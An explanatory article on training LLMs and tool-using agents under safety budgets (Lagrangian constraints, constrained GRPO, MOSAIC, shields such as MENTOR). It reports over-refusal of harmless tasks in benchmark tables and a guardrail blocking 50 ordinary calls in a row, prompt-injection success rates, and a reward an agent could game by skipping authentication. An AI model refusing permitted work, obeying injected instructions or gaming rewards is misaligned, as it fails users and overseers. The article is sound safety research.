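The formal model for this is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. In the version that Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) use in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, every action has a reward R and a cost C, and every policy π has two averages:

J_R(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)]

J_C(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ)]

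Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and γ is a number up to 1 that can give later steps less weight. The goal is to maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d, where d is the safety budget. Developers can add more costs, each with its own budget.

Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, describe text generation with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. In an agent loop, the text also includes tool results. Girgis and colleagues set the cost of a run to 1 if it breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't. J_C is then the share of runs with a violation, so a limit of d = 0.01 allows violations in at most 1% of runs.

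The best policy under a budget may have to be partly random. Suppose 5% of damage claims without a photo are false, and the assistant can't tell which. It can refund these claims immediately, or send them to a clerk who catches every false one but takes so long that some customers give up. If the budget allows false refunds on 1% of these claims, the best policy is to refund a random one in five immediately and send the rest to the clerk. This uses the whole budget because immediate refunds resolve more complaints than the clerk does.

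### How the multiplier enforces the budget

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises a single number, so the budget has to become part of the score. The usual way is to form the Lagrangian,

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0,

and look for the policy with the highest L when λ takes whatever value makes L lowest. If a policy is over budget, J_C − d is positive, and a large λ can push L down without limit. If the policy is within budget, the lowest value of L is J_R, which it reaches at λ = 0. The winning policy is therefore the one with the highest reward among those within budget, which is the solution to the original problem.

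Training approximates this search by repeating four steps:

1. The current policy attempts a batch of tasks.
2. Each run receives the score R − λC. The term λd is the same for every policy, so it can be left out.
3. A standard method such as GRPO makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.
4. The training software measures the average cost and updates the Lagrange multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)), where η is a step size.

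Suppose d = 0.01, η = 10 and λ = 1. If 5% of the runs include an improper refund, λ rises to 1 + 10 × 0.04 = 1.4, and each improper refund loses more points in the next batch. If the share later falls to 0.5%, λ drops by 0.05 and training puts more weight on resolving complaints.

This method is guaranteed to converge under certain conditions. According to *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026), the Lagrangian problem has the same solution as the original one if a Slater-type condition holds (roughly, that some policy stays strictly below the budget). But a policy that meets its budget on the training tasks may exceed it on new ones.

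### Why not use a fixed penalty?

A simpler method subtracts a penalty c for each violation and keeps c fixed throughout training. This is the Lagrangian method with the step size η set to zero. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (*Position*, 2025) argue against using it for non-negotiable requirements.

Their first objection is that a penalty may be unable to produce the result the developer wants. Suppose refunding photo-less claims at once raises the share of complaints resolved by 10 percentage points. With a penalty below 2, the best policy refunds all of them at once, and 5% of these runs break the rule. With a penalty above 2, the best policy sends all of them to the clerk. At exactly 2, every mixture of the two policies scores the same, so no penalty singles out the policy the developer wants, which refunds one in five at once. Ramirez and colleagues prove that in some problems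 the right solution is not even among the tied policies.

Penalties are also slow to tune, because the shop can't tell from a coefficient of 3 how many improper refunds to expect. It has to train the model, count the violations, and try again. In one example, Ramirez and colleagues needed seven complete training runs to find a penalty that removed half of a neural network's parameters, while a constrained method can reach that target in one run.

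Finally, a budget is easier to audit than a penalty. Raising d from 1% to 3% openly relaxes the requirement. Lowering a penalty relaxes it too, but can pass for routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit mere preferences, such as shorter replies.

### What an average permits

A budget of d = 0.01 allows 1,000 violations in 100,000 runs, and they can all occur in one type of task. If 1,000 of the shop's complaints involve gift cards, the assistant could mishandle every one and still be within budget. With a cost of 1 per violation, an improper refund of $3,800 also counts the same as one of $38. The shop could count the cost in dollars or give gift cards their own budget, but only if it anticipated the problem.

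Averages are even less informative when safe behaviour can have a negative cost, because safe answers can then offset unsafe ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model gives two answers with costs of −10 and 5, where anything above zero is unsafe. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a budget of zero even though half its answers are unsafe. In their experiments, one model's average cost was below the limit while nearly half its answers were unsafe, and further training with the Lagrangian method did not make it safer.

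Peng and colleagues replace each cost C with max(C, 0), so that a very safe answer can no longer offset an unsafe one. This reduced the number of unsafe answers in the same test. With a budget of zero, the model would then meet the constraint only if it gave no unsafe answers. But λ could only rise during training, and nothing guarantees that the model would meet the constraint.

Another approach is to increase confidence that the model meets its constraint on average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that the standard method doesn't show how likely the trained model is to do so, and adds a statistical guarantee. The shop could then be more confident that improper refunds stay below 1% on average, but it still wouldn't know which customers they affect.

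### From Safe RLHF to constrained GRPO

In 2023, Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University applied the Lagrangian method to chatbots in *Safe RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Dai and colleagues had workers rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings. They wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero, but this was too hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead.

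Three rounds of Safe RLHF training reduced the share of harmful answers from Alpaca-7B, a small model even in 2023, from 53.08% to 2.45% on the paper's test prompts. The multiplier doesn't account for the whole drop, because the later rounds also added new adversarial prompts and fresh human ratings. The paper tested the multiplier better by comparing it with seven fixed penalties, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high penalties improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and even moderate penalties did worse than the adjustable multiplier.

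Later researchers extended the method or reduced the training it requires. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies it to models that also read images. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) trains directly on human preferences, which reduces the number of models to train from three to two. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates text.

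Girgis and colleagues combined the method with GRPO, which normalises each group's scores by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. The obvious approach is to calculate R − λC first and then normalise the result. Girgis and colleagues show that this changes the weight on the cost from λ to

λ × (standard deviation of C) / (standard deviation of the combined score).

If the multipliers are applied before normalising, each goal's weight depends on how much the answers in each group vary, and changing one multiplier also changes the weight of every other goal. Constrained GRPO instead normalises the reward and each cost separately before applying the multipliers.

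They tested it on a simple grid game, school maths problems, and driving, where a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters planned a car's route. The driving test had three constraints, each with a target of 99% compliance.

| Ordinary driving scenes that met the constraint | Before reinforcement learning | Combined, then normalised | Normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collision caused by the car | 95.3% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
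| Stayed on the drivable area | 78.9% | 88.7% | 92.8% |
| Drove in the correct direction | 97.8% | 98.7% | 98.9% |

Normalising separately helped, mainly on the second constraint, but no version reached all three targets. The car left the drivable area in 7.2% of scenes, seven times the budget, and in 17% of a harder set of scenes. A safety budget is a target that training can miss, so developers still have to measure the trained model's violation rate on new tasks.

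### When normalisation cancels the multiplier

*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) identifies two ways a safety budget can fail under GRPO. One is an extreme case of the normalisation problem. Suppose the model gives four answers with equal rewards but costs of 0, 0, 1 and 1.

With λ = 1, the two costly answers score one point less than the other two. The average is half a point below the top score and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. With λ = 10, the gap is ten points, the average is five points below the top score, and the standard deviation is 5. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages as before.

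| Cost of the answer | Combined, then normalised: λ = 1 | λ = 10 | Normalised separately: λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +10 |
| 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +10 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −10 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −10 |

The multiplier λ can keep rising without making training any stricter. If the answers also differ in reward, a higher λ can still change their ranking, but it can't increase the group's overall influence on the model.

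In Han's experiments, the reward for answering a harmful request already depended on how harmless the answer was. Reward therefore fell as cost rose, so a higher λ only widened the gaps between scores, which normalisation then cancelled. λ rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, yet the model gave harmful answers to 10.2% of new adversarial prompts, compared with 8.9% after standard GRPO with no budget.

### When the scorer is biased

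The other failure comes from the scorer, the model or program that estimates the cost. GRPO compares answers within a group, so the scorer only has to rank them correctly. Training adjusts the multiplier by comparing the scorer's average estimate with the budget, so that average has to be accurate, and a scorer that ranks answers well can still get it wrong.

If the scorer's average is too high by b, λ stops moving when the true rate is d − b, not d. Suppose the shop sets a 1% budget but its scorer wrongly flags 2% of proper runs. Even a perfect assistant would appear over budget, so λ would rise to its maximum, and the assistant would learn to avoid refunds that customers are owed. If the scorer instead missed three out of four improper refunds, a true rate of 4% would be measured as 1%, and λ would not rise.

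Han set budgets of 10% for harmful answers and 10% for refusals of harmless requests. The scorer, a small open-weight model, measured an average refusal rate of 18%, while a stronger judge model measured 2%. The refusal multiplier therefore kept rising and pushed the model being trained not to refuse, which made the harm budget harder to meet.

To confirm the cause, Han distorted a second scorer's scores without changing their order. Inflated scores drove both multipliers to their maximum in all three repetitions. Deflated scores switched the constraint off in all three, and harm was no lower than without a budget.

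Han used about 200 labelled answers per question to correct the scorer's average, and applied the corrected scores to the penalty and the multiplier. Han kept the original scores in the basic reward because the correction gives some different answers identical scores, and GRPO could not then compare them. To fix the normalisation problem, Han used the separate normalisation of Girgis and colleagues. The table shows averages over three repetitions.

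| Training | Harmful answers on new prompts | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO, no budget | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Budget with only the scorer corrected | 10.2% | not reported |
| Budget with only the normalisation corrected | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| Budget with both corrected | 4.8% | 4.0% |

Neither repair was enough alone. The refusal figures come from only 100 harmless requests, and on a larger set of 400 the repaired model refused no more than 2%. For comparison, instructing the untrained model to decline harmful requests reduced harmful answers to 5.0%, but the model then refused 25% of the 100 harmless requests.

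Han also tested fixed penalties. With one scorer, a penalty of 2 worked about as well as the budget, but Han knew to try 2 only because the multiplier had peaked there. With the other scorer, the same penalty left 9.7% of answers harmful, compared with 7.1% for the corrected budget. This supports the argument that penalties have to be retuned for each new set-up.

Han tested only vision-language models that answer single requests, mainly one with 2 billion parameters, and did not test agents that call tools. The cancellation follows from arithmetic, so it would also affect an agent whose runs had equal rewards, but the size of the improvement may not carry over to agents. A 10% budget is also far looser than a shop would accept for refunds, and checking a 0.1% budget would take many more labelled examples because violations would be rare.

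### A penalty that applies only over budget

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that the Lagrangian method's guarantee holds only for an average over the policies that training passes through, and that developers can't obtain this average policy by averaging the parameters of large models. In the example of the claims without photos, λ could swing back and forth around 2, and the assistant could alternate between refunding every claim immediately and refunding none. The average over training might meet the 1% budget even if the final model broke the rule in 5% of these runs.

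Pandit and colleagues also criticise the cost model in *Safe RLHF*. Because it learns from comparisons, it can give a safe answer an unsafe score just for being less safe than another safe answer. It also reacts to keywords. In one case it rated a refusal as unsafe, apparently because the refusal contained words such as "dangerous" and "unethical". They train their own cost model on safe and unsafe labels instead of comparisons.

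Their alternative keeps λ fixed and maximises

J_R(π) − λ max(J_C(π) − d, 0).

The penalty is zero within the budget and grows with the excess above it. For the photo-less claims, any λ above 2 now makes the intended policy the best one, because refunding one claim in five immediately incurs no penalty and each further immediate refund adds more penalty than reward. Ramirez and colleagues exclude this kind of penalty from their criticism, so the two papers conflict less than their titles suggest.

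Pandit and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and R_max and λ ≥ R_max/ε, the best policy exceeds the budget d by at most ε. This is because a policy that stays within budget incurs no penalty, so going over is worthwhile only if the extra reward, which is at most R_max, is at least as large as the penalty. With rewards between 0 and 1, a shop that wanted to go over its budget by at most 0.1 percentage points would need λ = 1,000.

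The proof assumes that training finds the best policy, which nobody can guarantee for a large language model. Pandit and colleagues also use a moderate λ instead of calculating it from the theorem. Human evaluators preferred their model's answers in about 60% of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness, but these comparisons don't measure how often the model exceeds a limit.

Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee also still applies only to the average, so a model that satisfied their theorem could still make all 1,000 improper refunds to gift cards. They decided against a limit on every answer because training would then depend on the worst answer the model could give, which they expect to be brittle. To rule out a particular refund, the shop has to stop it during the run, with a rule or with a shield, which removes unsafe actions before they happen.

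## Which tool-using agents have been trained for safety, and what did they gain?

Researchers have tested most safety budgets on models that answer a single request. Only a few projects have trained agents that work in several steps, and they differ in what the training enforces:

- Some set an explicit limit. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GPAGENTBENCH-2K*, limit a simulated family doctor's wrong decisions and its spending on tests. Si, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents*, minimise spending on language models while holding reliability above a target.
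- Others change the reward. *SafeSearch* (2025) rewards a search agent for being both safe and helpful. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, penalise agents that use too many tokens, tool calls or steps.
- MOSAIC, by Agarwal and colleagues, trains agents to prefer the safer of two trajectories, without limiting how often they may act unsafely.

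The simulated doctor, GPAgent, appears to be the only one of these agents with an explicit limit on harm. Other explicit limits apply to resources. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) caps what an agent can spend on tools, and *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (2025) uses constrained reinforcement learning to shorten a model's reasoning.

Resource use is easier to limit than harm because software can count tokens and dollars exactly, while someone has to judge whether a refund was improper. Chen and colleagues could limit harm because every patient record came with the correct decision.

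### A clinical agent with a safety budget

GPAgentBench-2K simulates a general practice using 2,428 cases from real visits. The agent questions a simulated patient and can request examinations and tests. It then either diagnoses and treats the patient or refers them to a specialist. Two senior physicians checked every case, including whether each referral was necessary.

Chen and colleagues trained a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, using the constrained GRPO of Girgis and colleagues. The model earned rewards for correct diagnoses and treatments. It incurred a safety cost of 1 if it treated a patient who needed a specialist or referred one who did not, and the budget for this cost was zero. A second budget allowed an average of $100 for tests per consultation. For comparison, they trained another copy with plain GRPO, which optimises a single combined reward. These are the results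 on 485 test cases:

| | Before training | Plain GRPO | Constrained GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 40.4% | 48.5% | 52.2% |
| Required referrals missed | 89.6% | 83.6% | 82.1% |
| Other patients referred unnecessarily | 21.1% | 28.5% | 26.1% |
| Average cost of tests | $445 | $438 | $435 |

Constrained GRPO did better than plain GRPO on every measure, but it still missed 82.1% of required referrals. Among the 201 patients who needed a referral, it missed about 3 fewer than plain GRPO, a difference that could easily be chance. Compared with the untrained model, it missed about 15 fewer referrals but made about 14 more unnecessary ones. Some of the mistakes it avoided were serious. In one case, the untrained model found a rectal mass and tried to treat the cancer itself, while the trained agent referred the patient urgently.

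The agent also exceeded both budgets. It made the wrong decision in 49% of cases, against a budget of zero, and spent more than four times its allowance on tests. Larger models without this training missed fewer referrals. GPT-5.4 missed 51.2% and Claude Opus 4.7 missed 67.2%. Kimi K2.6 missed 40.3%, but it also referred 71.8% of the patients who did not need a specialist.

### Why the multiplier had a cap

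With a safety budget of zero, the Lagrange multiplier can only rise, so Chen and colleagues capped it at 6 to stop safety from dominating the updates and destabilising training.

Constrained GRPO normalises reward and cost separately, so when the multiplier reaches its cap, a typical difference in safety counts six times as much as a typical difference in reward. That is still strong pressure, but the multiplier then works like the fixed penalty that Ramirez and colleagues criticise, because it can't rise further when the agent is over budget. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee compliance.

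The definition of the safety cost may be a bigger problem than the cap. It counts a missed referral the same as an unnecessary one, although missing a cancer is usually much worse than wasting a specialist's time. An agent that never referred anyone would be wrong in only 41% of the test cases, so this measure would rate it safer than the trained agent. A separate cap on missed referrals would fix this, though the agent would still have to learn which patients need a referral.

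### How MOSAIC works

MOSAIC changes both the agent's loop and its training. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It writes a plan for what to do next.
2. It can then write a safety check, which considers possible harm, irreversible effects, changes to permissions and risks in the latest tool result. No outside software decides when a check is needed. The agent either writes one or skips it.
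3. It calls a tool, gives its final answer, or calls a refusal tool with a reason.

For example, someone might email the shop's assistant and tell it to refund an order they never placed. The assistant could plan the refund, notice during the check that the sender didn't place the order, and call the refusal tool instead of `issue_refund`.

Because refusal is a tool call, training can reinforce it like any other action, and the reason for it appears in the log. But calling the refusal tool ends the run, so if the email also contained a genuine complaint, the customer would get no help with it. The guard feedback that Mou and colleagues tested avoids this by letting the agent continue with the user's task.

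### Comparing trajectories in pairs

Agarwal and colleagues compare trajectories with each other so that early refusals score higher than late ones. For each training task, the agent produces four trajectories, and GPT-4o compares every pair. A trajectory gets 1 point for each comparison it wins and half a point for each tie, so its score ranges from 0 to 3.

In one example, a user asked for a summary of research on sound therapy. The best trajectory, in which the agent found, read and summarised a research file, earned 2.5 points. A refusal earned 2, and two general answers that used no tools earned 1 and 0.5. Under the judge's instructions, agents should not refuse harmless tasks, so this ranking is questionable. Agarwal and colleagues interpret it as a preference for refusing over giving unverified information, but an agent trained on it could also learn to refuse too often.

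The full reward, which GRPO then maximises, is

R(τ) = r_align + r_fmt − p_len.

The first term, r_align, is the score from the comparisons. The second, r_fmt, gives up to 2 points for correctly formatted output. The last, p_len, penalises turns longer than 400 tokens. A turn of L tokens loses max(0, (L − 400)/400) points, so a 600-token turn loses half a point.

The trajectories are only compared with each other, so if all four are unsafe, the least harmful one can still earn the full 3 points. Good formatting and short turns can also make up for a lower safety score, since all three terms are added together.

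### What MOSAIC changed

Agarwal and colleagues trained three small open-weight models on tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, then tested them on other suites. The first three rows below come from AgentHarm and the rest from Agent Security Bench. Direct injections appear in the user's message and indirect ones in a tool result. Each cell shows the result before and after training.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Phi-4 |
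|---|---|---|---|
| Harm score | 0.18 → 0.09 | 0.09 → 0.08 | 0.06 → 0.09 |
| Harmful tasks refused | 74% → 87% | 86% → 89% | 94% → 88% |
| Harmless tasks refused | 13% → 15% | 13% → 23% | 43% → 19% |
| Direct injections that succeeded | 55% → 42% | 46% → 29% | 19% → 28% |
| Indirect injections that succeeded | 40% → 33% | 46% → 43% | 28% → 39% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 90% → 84% | 44% → 85% | 78% → 91% |

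Qwen2.5 improved most on safety and is the source of the paper's headline claim that harm fell by up to 50%. In a separate privacy test, its rate of leaking sensitive information fell from 32% to 26%, and it became slightly more helpful.

Qwen3 mainly became better at finishing tasks. Training cut its output on harmless AgentHarm tasks from 1,172 tokens per turn to 262, so the length penalty probably explains much of that gain. Qwen3 wrote a safety check on only 0.1% of turns in AgentHarm, compared with 72% for Qwen2.5, so explicit checks can't explain much of its improvement.

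Phi-4 became less safe on all four safety measures in the table. Before training it refused 43% of harmless tasks, and training made it more willing to act in general. Successful indirect injections rose from 28% to 39%, which would matter to a shop whose assistant reads emails from strangers, though Agarwal and colleagues describe the losses as small. Training meant to improve safety can therefore reduce it, so developers have to test each model separately.

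Agarwal and colleagues did not train GPT-4o or GPT-5. They only gave these models MOSAIC's prompt structure and refusal tool.

| | GPT-4o, prompt only | GPT-5, prompt only |
|---|---|---|
| Harm score | 0.31 → 0.07 | 0.11 → 0.06 |
| Harmful tasks refused | 0% → 92% | 0% → 91% |
| Harmless tasks refused | 0% → 19% | 0% → 24% |
| Direct injections that succeeded | 76% → 21% | 42% → 26% |
| Indirect injections that succeeded | 67% → 27% | 3% → 2% |
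| Harmless tasks completed | 89% → 93% | 98% → 99% |

The 0% refusal rates probably reflect the lack of a refusal tool, because GPT-5 had a low harm score even without one. The claim that trained open models outperform GPT-4o and GPT-5 depends on comparing them with the versions that lack this tool. With the prompt structure, both GPT models had lower harm scores and resisted injections better than any of the three trained models. For companies that use large commercial models, the prompt and the refusal tool may be the most useful parts of MOSAIC.

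### Which parts of MOSAIC helped

In a test of MOSAIC with Qwen2.5, a judge scored each trajectory on its own instead of comparing pairs. The agent trained this way refused 79% of harmful tasks, compared with 87% under pairwise comparison. Direct injections succeeded 51% of the time instead of 42%, and indirect ones 44% instead of 33%. This is reasonably good evidence that pairwise comparison helps, though only for one model.

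The evidence for a separate safety check is mixed. Without it, the agent refused only 59% of harmful tasks, and direct injections succeeded 49% of the time. But removing the check also lowered the success rate of indirect injections from 33% to 24% and raised the completion rate on harmless tasks from 84% to 94%. Agarwal and colleagues write that removing the check increases the success of both kinds of injection, but their results show the opposite for indirect ones. Indirect injections are the main concern for the refund assistant, so the version without the check might be better for it.

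### Constraints on spending

Conformal constrained policy optimisation, the method of Si and colleagues, reduces the cost of answering questions with two language models. In each round, a cheap model proposes an answer, and GPT-4o checks it and offers its own. A small neural network then either picks one of the answers or starts another round, with a maximum of four rounds. Reinforcement learning trains only this network, not the language models.

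The network learns to minimise the bill while meeting a reliability target such as 90%. The system can return several answers, and counts as reliable if the right one is among them whenever some sequence of choices could have produced it. Conformal prediction, a statistical technique, uses questions with known answers to set how many candidates the system keeps.

On one set of questions that require several searches, the method met its 90% target at a total cost of 6.6 cents for 200 questions, compared with 7.5 to 7.8 cents for similar constrained methods. But it returned an average of 2.35 answers per question. A refund assistant has to choose one account to pay, so a guarantee that the right account is on a list would not prevent a bad refund.

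Lamb and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters to complete tasks in simulated apps within a budget of tokens, tool calls or steps. The agent sees its total and remaining budget at every turn. Even with this information, the larger model without further training finished only 37% of tasks within a 36-step budget.

The study compared several rewards. Gate gives no reward for a run that exceeds its budget. Gate-Neg gives −1, so failing within budget scores higher than succeeding over budget. Dual combines a penalty for the size of the overspend with one that rises when the agent often exceeds a particular budget, much like a Lagrange multiplier. Each budget has its own multiplier, because a single average would let the agent offset overspending on tight budgets by staying well under generous ones.

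Gate-Neg generally kept agents within budget most often, but it made them fail more tasks. Its success rate within budget averaged 6.0 percentage points below that of the best method at each budget, compared with 3.3 for Gate and 2.9 for Dual. No reward produced perfect compliance, but this matters less for step budgets than for harm, because the harness can count steps and stop the agent at the limit.

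Stopping runs at the limit during training worked less well, leaving agents 7.6 points behind the best method on average. That is more than twice the gap for Gate, which lets agents overspend and then gives them no reward. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the extra steps help because the agent learns from its mistakes. If the same applies to harm, which they did not test, a shop training its assistant in simulation should let some improper refunds go through and penalise them, rather than block every one.

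### Does task training weaken refusals?

Many agents are trained for task success with no limit on unsafe actions. For example, *SENTINEL* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small customer-service agent on new tasks that targeted its past failures, raising its success rate on retail tasks in τ²-bench from 66.4% to 74.9%. The main reward depends only on the final database and the reply, so the agent could earn it by refunding the right card without first authenticating the customer. The training also includes checks on intermediate tool calls, which could catch some of these shortcuts.

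The evidence on refusals comes mainly from agents that search the web. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) compares models trained by reinforcement learning to search with ordinary instruction-tuned versions. The two groups were about equally safe without an attack. Under attack, the search-trained models' refusals fell by up to 23.8% and the safety of their search queries by up to 69.6%. The attacks were less effective against the instruction-tuned models, which more often turned a harmful request into a safer search, such as one about the legal consequences of money laundering.

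Some of this weakness may come from using search rather than from training. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) reports that models refused less often once they could retrieve information, without any retraining. Instructions such as "search the web" may lead a model to focus on completing the task instead of considering whether it should. Adding safety instructions to the prompt recovered only part of the loss.

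Both groups of models in that comparison could search, so search alone doesn't fully explain the difference under attack. Training for task success therefore seems to make refusals easier to overcome, and a developer who tests only with ordinary requests could miss the change. It is less clear whether the same happens to agents that issue refunds or edit files.

Adding safety to the reward can make an agent safer, but it can also make it too cautious. *SafeSearch* reports that on OR-Bench, a test of needless refusals, its training reduced harmful answers from 10.7% to 6.6% but raised refusals from 5.4% to 12.1%. Without the reward for helpfulness, the refusal rate was more than twice as high. Some of the answers counted as refusals offered a safe alternative, so users probably lose less help than these figures suggest. A shop that penalised its assistant for improper refunds without rewarding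 proper ones could expect it to turn away many more honest customers.

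## How do shields and safety filters act before harm becomes unavoidable?

A shield uses a model of what can happen next to check whether an agent could still avoid harm after an action. If the agent couldn't, the shield removes or replaces the action, even if the action breaks no rule by itself. Most rule-based guardrails check only the proposed call and what came before it, and training under a safety budget only limits how often harm occurs on average.

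Suppose the shop wants no customer to receive both the goods and a refund. A customer changes her mind about an order the courier has not yet collected. If the assistant refunds her first, nothing has gone wrong yet, but the courier could collect the parcel before the assistant stops the shipment. The assistant can rule this out only by cancelling the shipment first. A developer who foresaw the problem could write a rule for it, but a shield derives the right order of actions from the shop's goal and a description of what the courier can do.

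### Finding the point of no return

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, adapted shields to agents that learn by trial and error. Their method works like this:

1. Developers write a safety condition in a formal language, such as "never both refunded and shipped".
2. They describe the environment in simplified form by listing what it might do in each state. The description needs no probabilities.
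3. Software combines the condition and the description into a game. In each round the environment picks an event and the agent picks an action. The agent loses if it ever reaches an unsafe state.
4. The software computes the winning region W, the set of states from which the agent can avoid losing whatever the environment does. It starts with all the safe states and removes any state where some event would leave the agent with no action that stays in the set. It repeats this until nothing changes.
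5. During a run, the shield allows an action only if it leads to a state in W.

For the shop's order, the result would be:

| State of the order | Unsafe now? | In W? |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the courier, not refunded | no | yes |
| Waiting for the courier, refunded | no | no, because the courier may collect it next |
| Shipment cancelled, not refunded | no | yes |
| Shipment cancelled, refunded | no | yes |
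| Shipped, refunded | yes | no |

The shield therefore withholds `issue_refund` while the order is waiting and makes it available once the assistant has cancelled the shipment.

Alshiekh and colleagues use a water tank as their example. The level must stay below 100 litres, and the inflow valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. The valve lets in up to 2 litres per second, so opening it could add 6 litres before the agent can close it. The shield therefore stops the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres.

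A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or check the agent's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. Either way, it protects the agent during and after training, which matters if the agent learns in the real world rather than in a simulator. A shield that replaces actions has to stay on after training, because the agent may never learn to avoid the unsafe ones.

Alshiekh and colleagues proved that an agent with a shield never breaks the safety condition, however badly the agent has learned. They also proved that the shield removes an action only if the environment, as described, could then force a violation. Both proofs assume that the description includes everything the environment can do. If the courier sometimes ignores cancellations and the description leaves this out, a customer can still end up with both the goods and the refund. Once the environment does something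 outside the description, the shield stops restricting the agent, because the game then counts as won. A developer would need to add a separate response for this case, such as stopping the run.

### MENTOR builds a shield from a manual

Company rules and customer emails are written in ordinary language, which the game cannot use directly. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to translate them.

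MENTOR translates a company's manual into formal rules once, before any runs. One model writes the rules, a second writes test runs and labels them as compliant or not, and a third settles disagreements between the two. Agreement is some evidence that the rules are right, but the models could misread the manual in the same way. Claude Opus 5 was used for all three roles in the main tests.

The finished specification has two parts. Rules about the order of tool calls become a game, and the software marks which tools in each state are unsafe and which bring the agent closer to finishing its task. Rules about arguments go to a solver, which can also find values the rules permit.

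In one example, the manual requires employees to check the distance before booking a trip and forbids flights under 500 km. It also allows business class only for urgent trips when no economy seats are left. An employee asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago.

1. A language model called the labeler converts the request into a structured event and records that the employee gave no urgent reason. MENTOR notes that the agent now has a duty to complete a booking.
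2. The agent tries to book a train. MENTOR blocks the call, quotes the rule and suggests checking the distance.
3. The agent checks the distance, and the tool replies in free text. The labeler classifies the answer as 500 km or more, so flights remain available.
4. The agent requests a business-class flight. MENTOR blocks it and suggests the same call with economy class.
5. The agent books the economy flight. MENTOR now allows the `done` call that ends the run, which it would have refused while the booking was outstanding.

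Neither Agent-C nor MENTOR can force an agent to finish. Agent-C can only end an unfinished run with an error. In the main tests, MENTOR stopped blocking `done` after 25 calls, even if the agent had not completed its duties.

### Giving advice or changing the probabilities

MENTOR can add its advice to the tool's output as text, as in the example. This works with any model but only helps if the agent follows the advice. With open-weight models, MENTOR can also change the probabilities of the agent's next token. It sets the probabilities of unsafe choices to zero, adds a bonus to those of helpful ones, and rescales them all to sum to 1.

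Suppose, for simplicity, that each tool name is a single token and the agent has not yet checked the distance. With the bonus of 0.5 that Anand and colleagues used, the probabilities might change like this:

| Next tool | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| `book_train`, unsafe | 0.70 | 0 |
| `check_distance`, helpful | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Another tool, allowed | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The helpful tool's score rises to 0.6, three quarters of the new total of 0.8. If the agent still picks something else, the bonus doubles to 1.0 at the next step.

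This method constrains each argument separately, so the agent can still combine arguments in a way that breaks a rule. MENTOR therefore also checks the finished call. Developers also have to adapt the method to each model's format for tool calls.

### How much MENTOR helped

Anand and colleagues tested MENTOR on 191 tasks from MANTRA, a test suite with four areas, two of them adapted from τ²-bench. Each agent attempted every task five times. The table shows average success rates, calculated from their results with each area weighted equally.

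| | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Qwen3 (8B) | Qwen3.6 (27B) | Gemma 4 (E4B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 28% | 47% | 62% | 46% |
| AgentSpec | 33% | 56% | 65% | 48% |
| Progent | 31% | 47% | 59% | 48% |
| DynaGuard | 30% | 37% | 45% | 34% |
| MENTOR, advice only | 55% | 72% | 68% | 66% |
| MENTOR, changed probabilities | 57% | 66% | 65% | 63% |

MENTOR helped the weaker models most. Its advice raised GPT-5.4 mini from 57% to 69% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 61% to 67%. With advice, Qwen3 did better than either of them did without a guardrail, but both are small commercial models, so the result doesn't show that a shielded 8B model can match a leading one.

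Much of MENTOR's advantage over other guardrails seems to come from suggesting what to do next. In one run, DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row, including simple lookups, because its judge misclassified each one as needing the user's confirmation. The comparison may still be biased towards MENTOR, because its developers also created MANTRA and used their own translation process to write the rules for AgentSpec.

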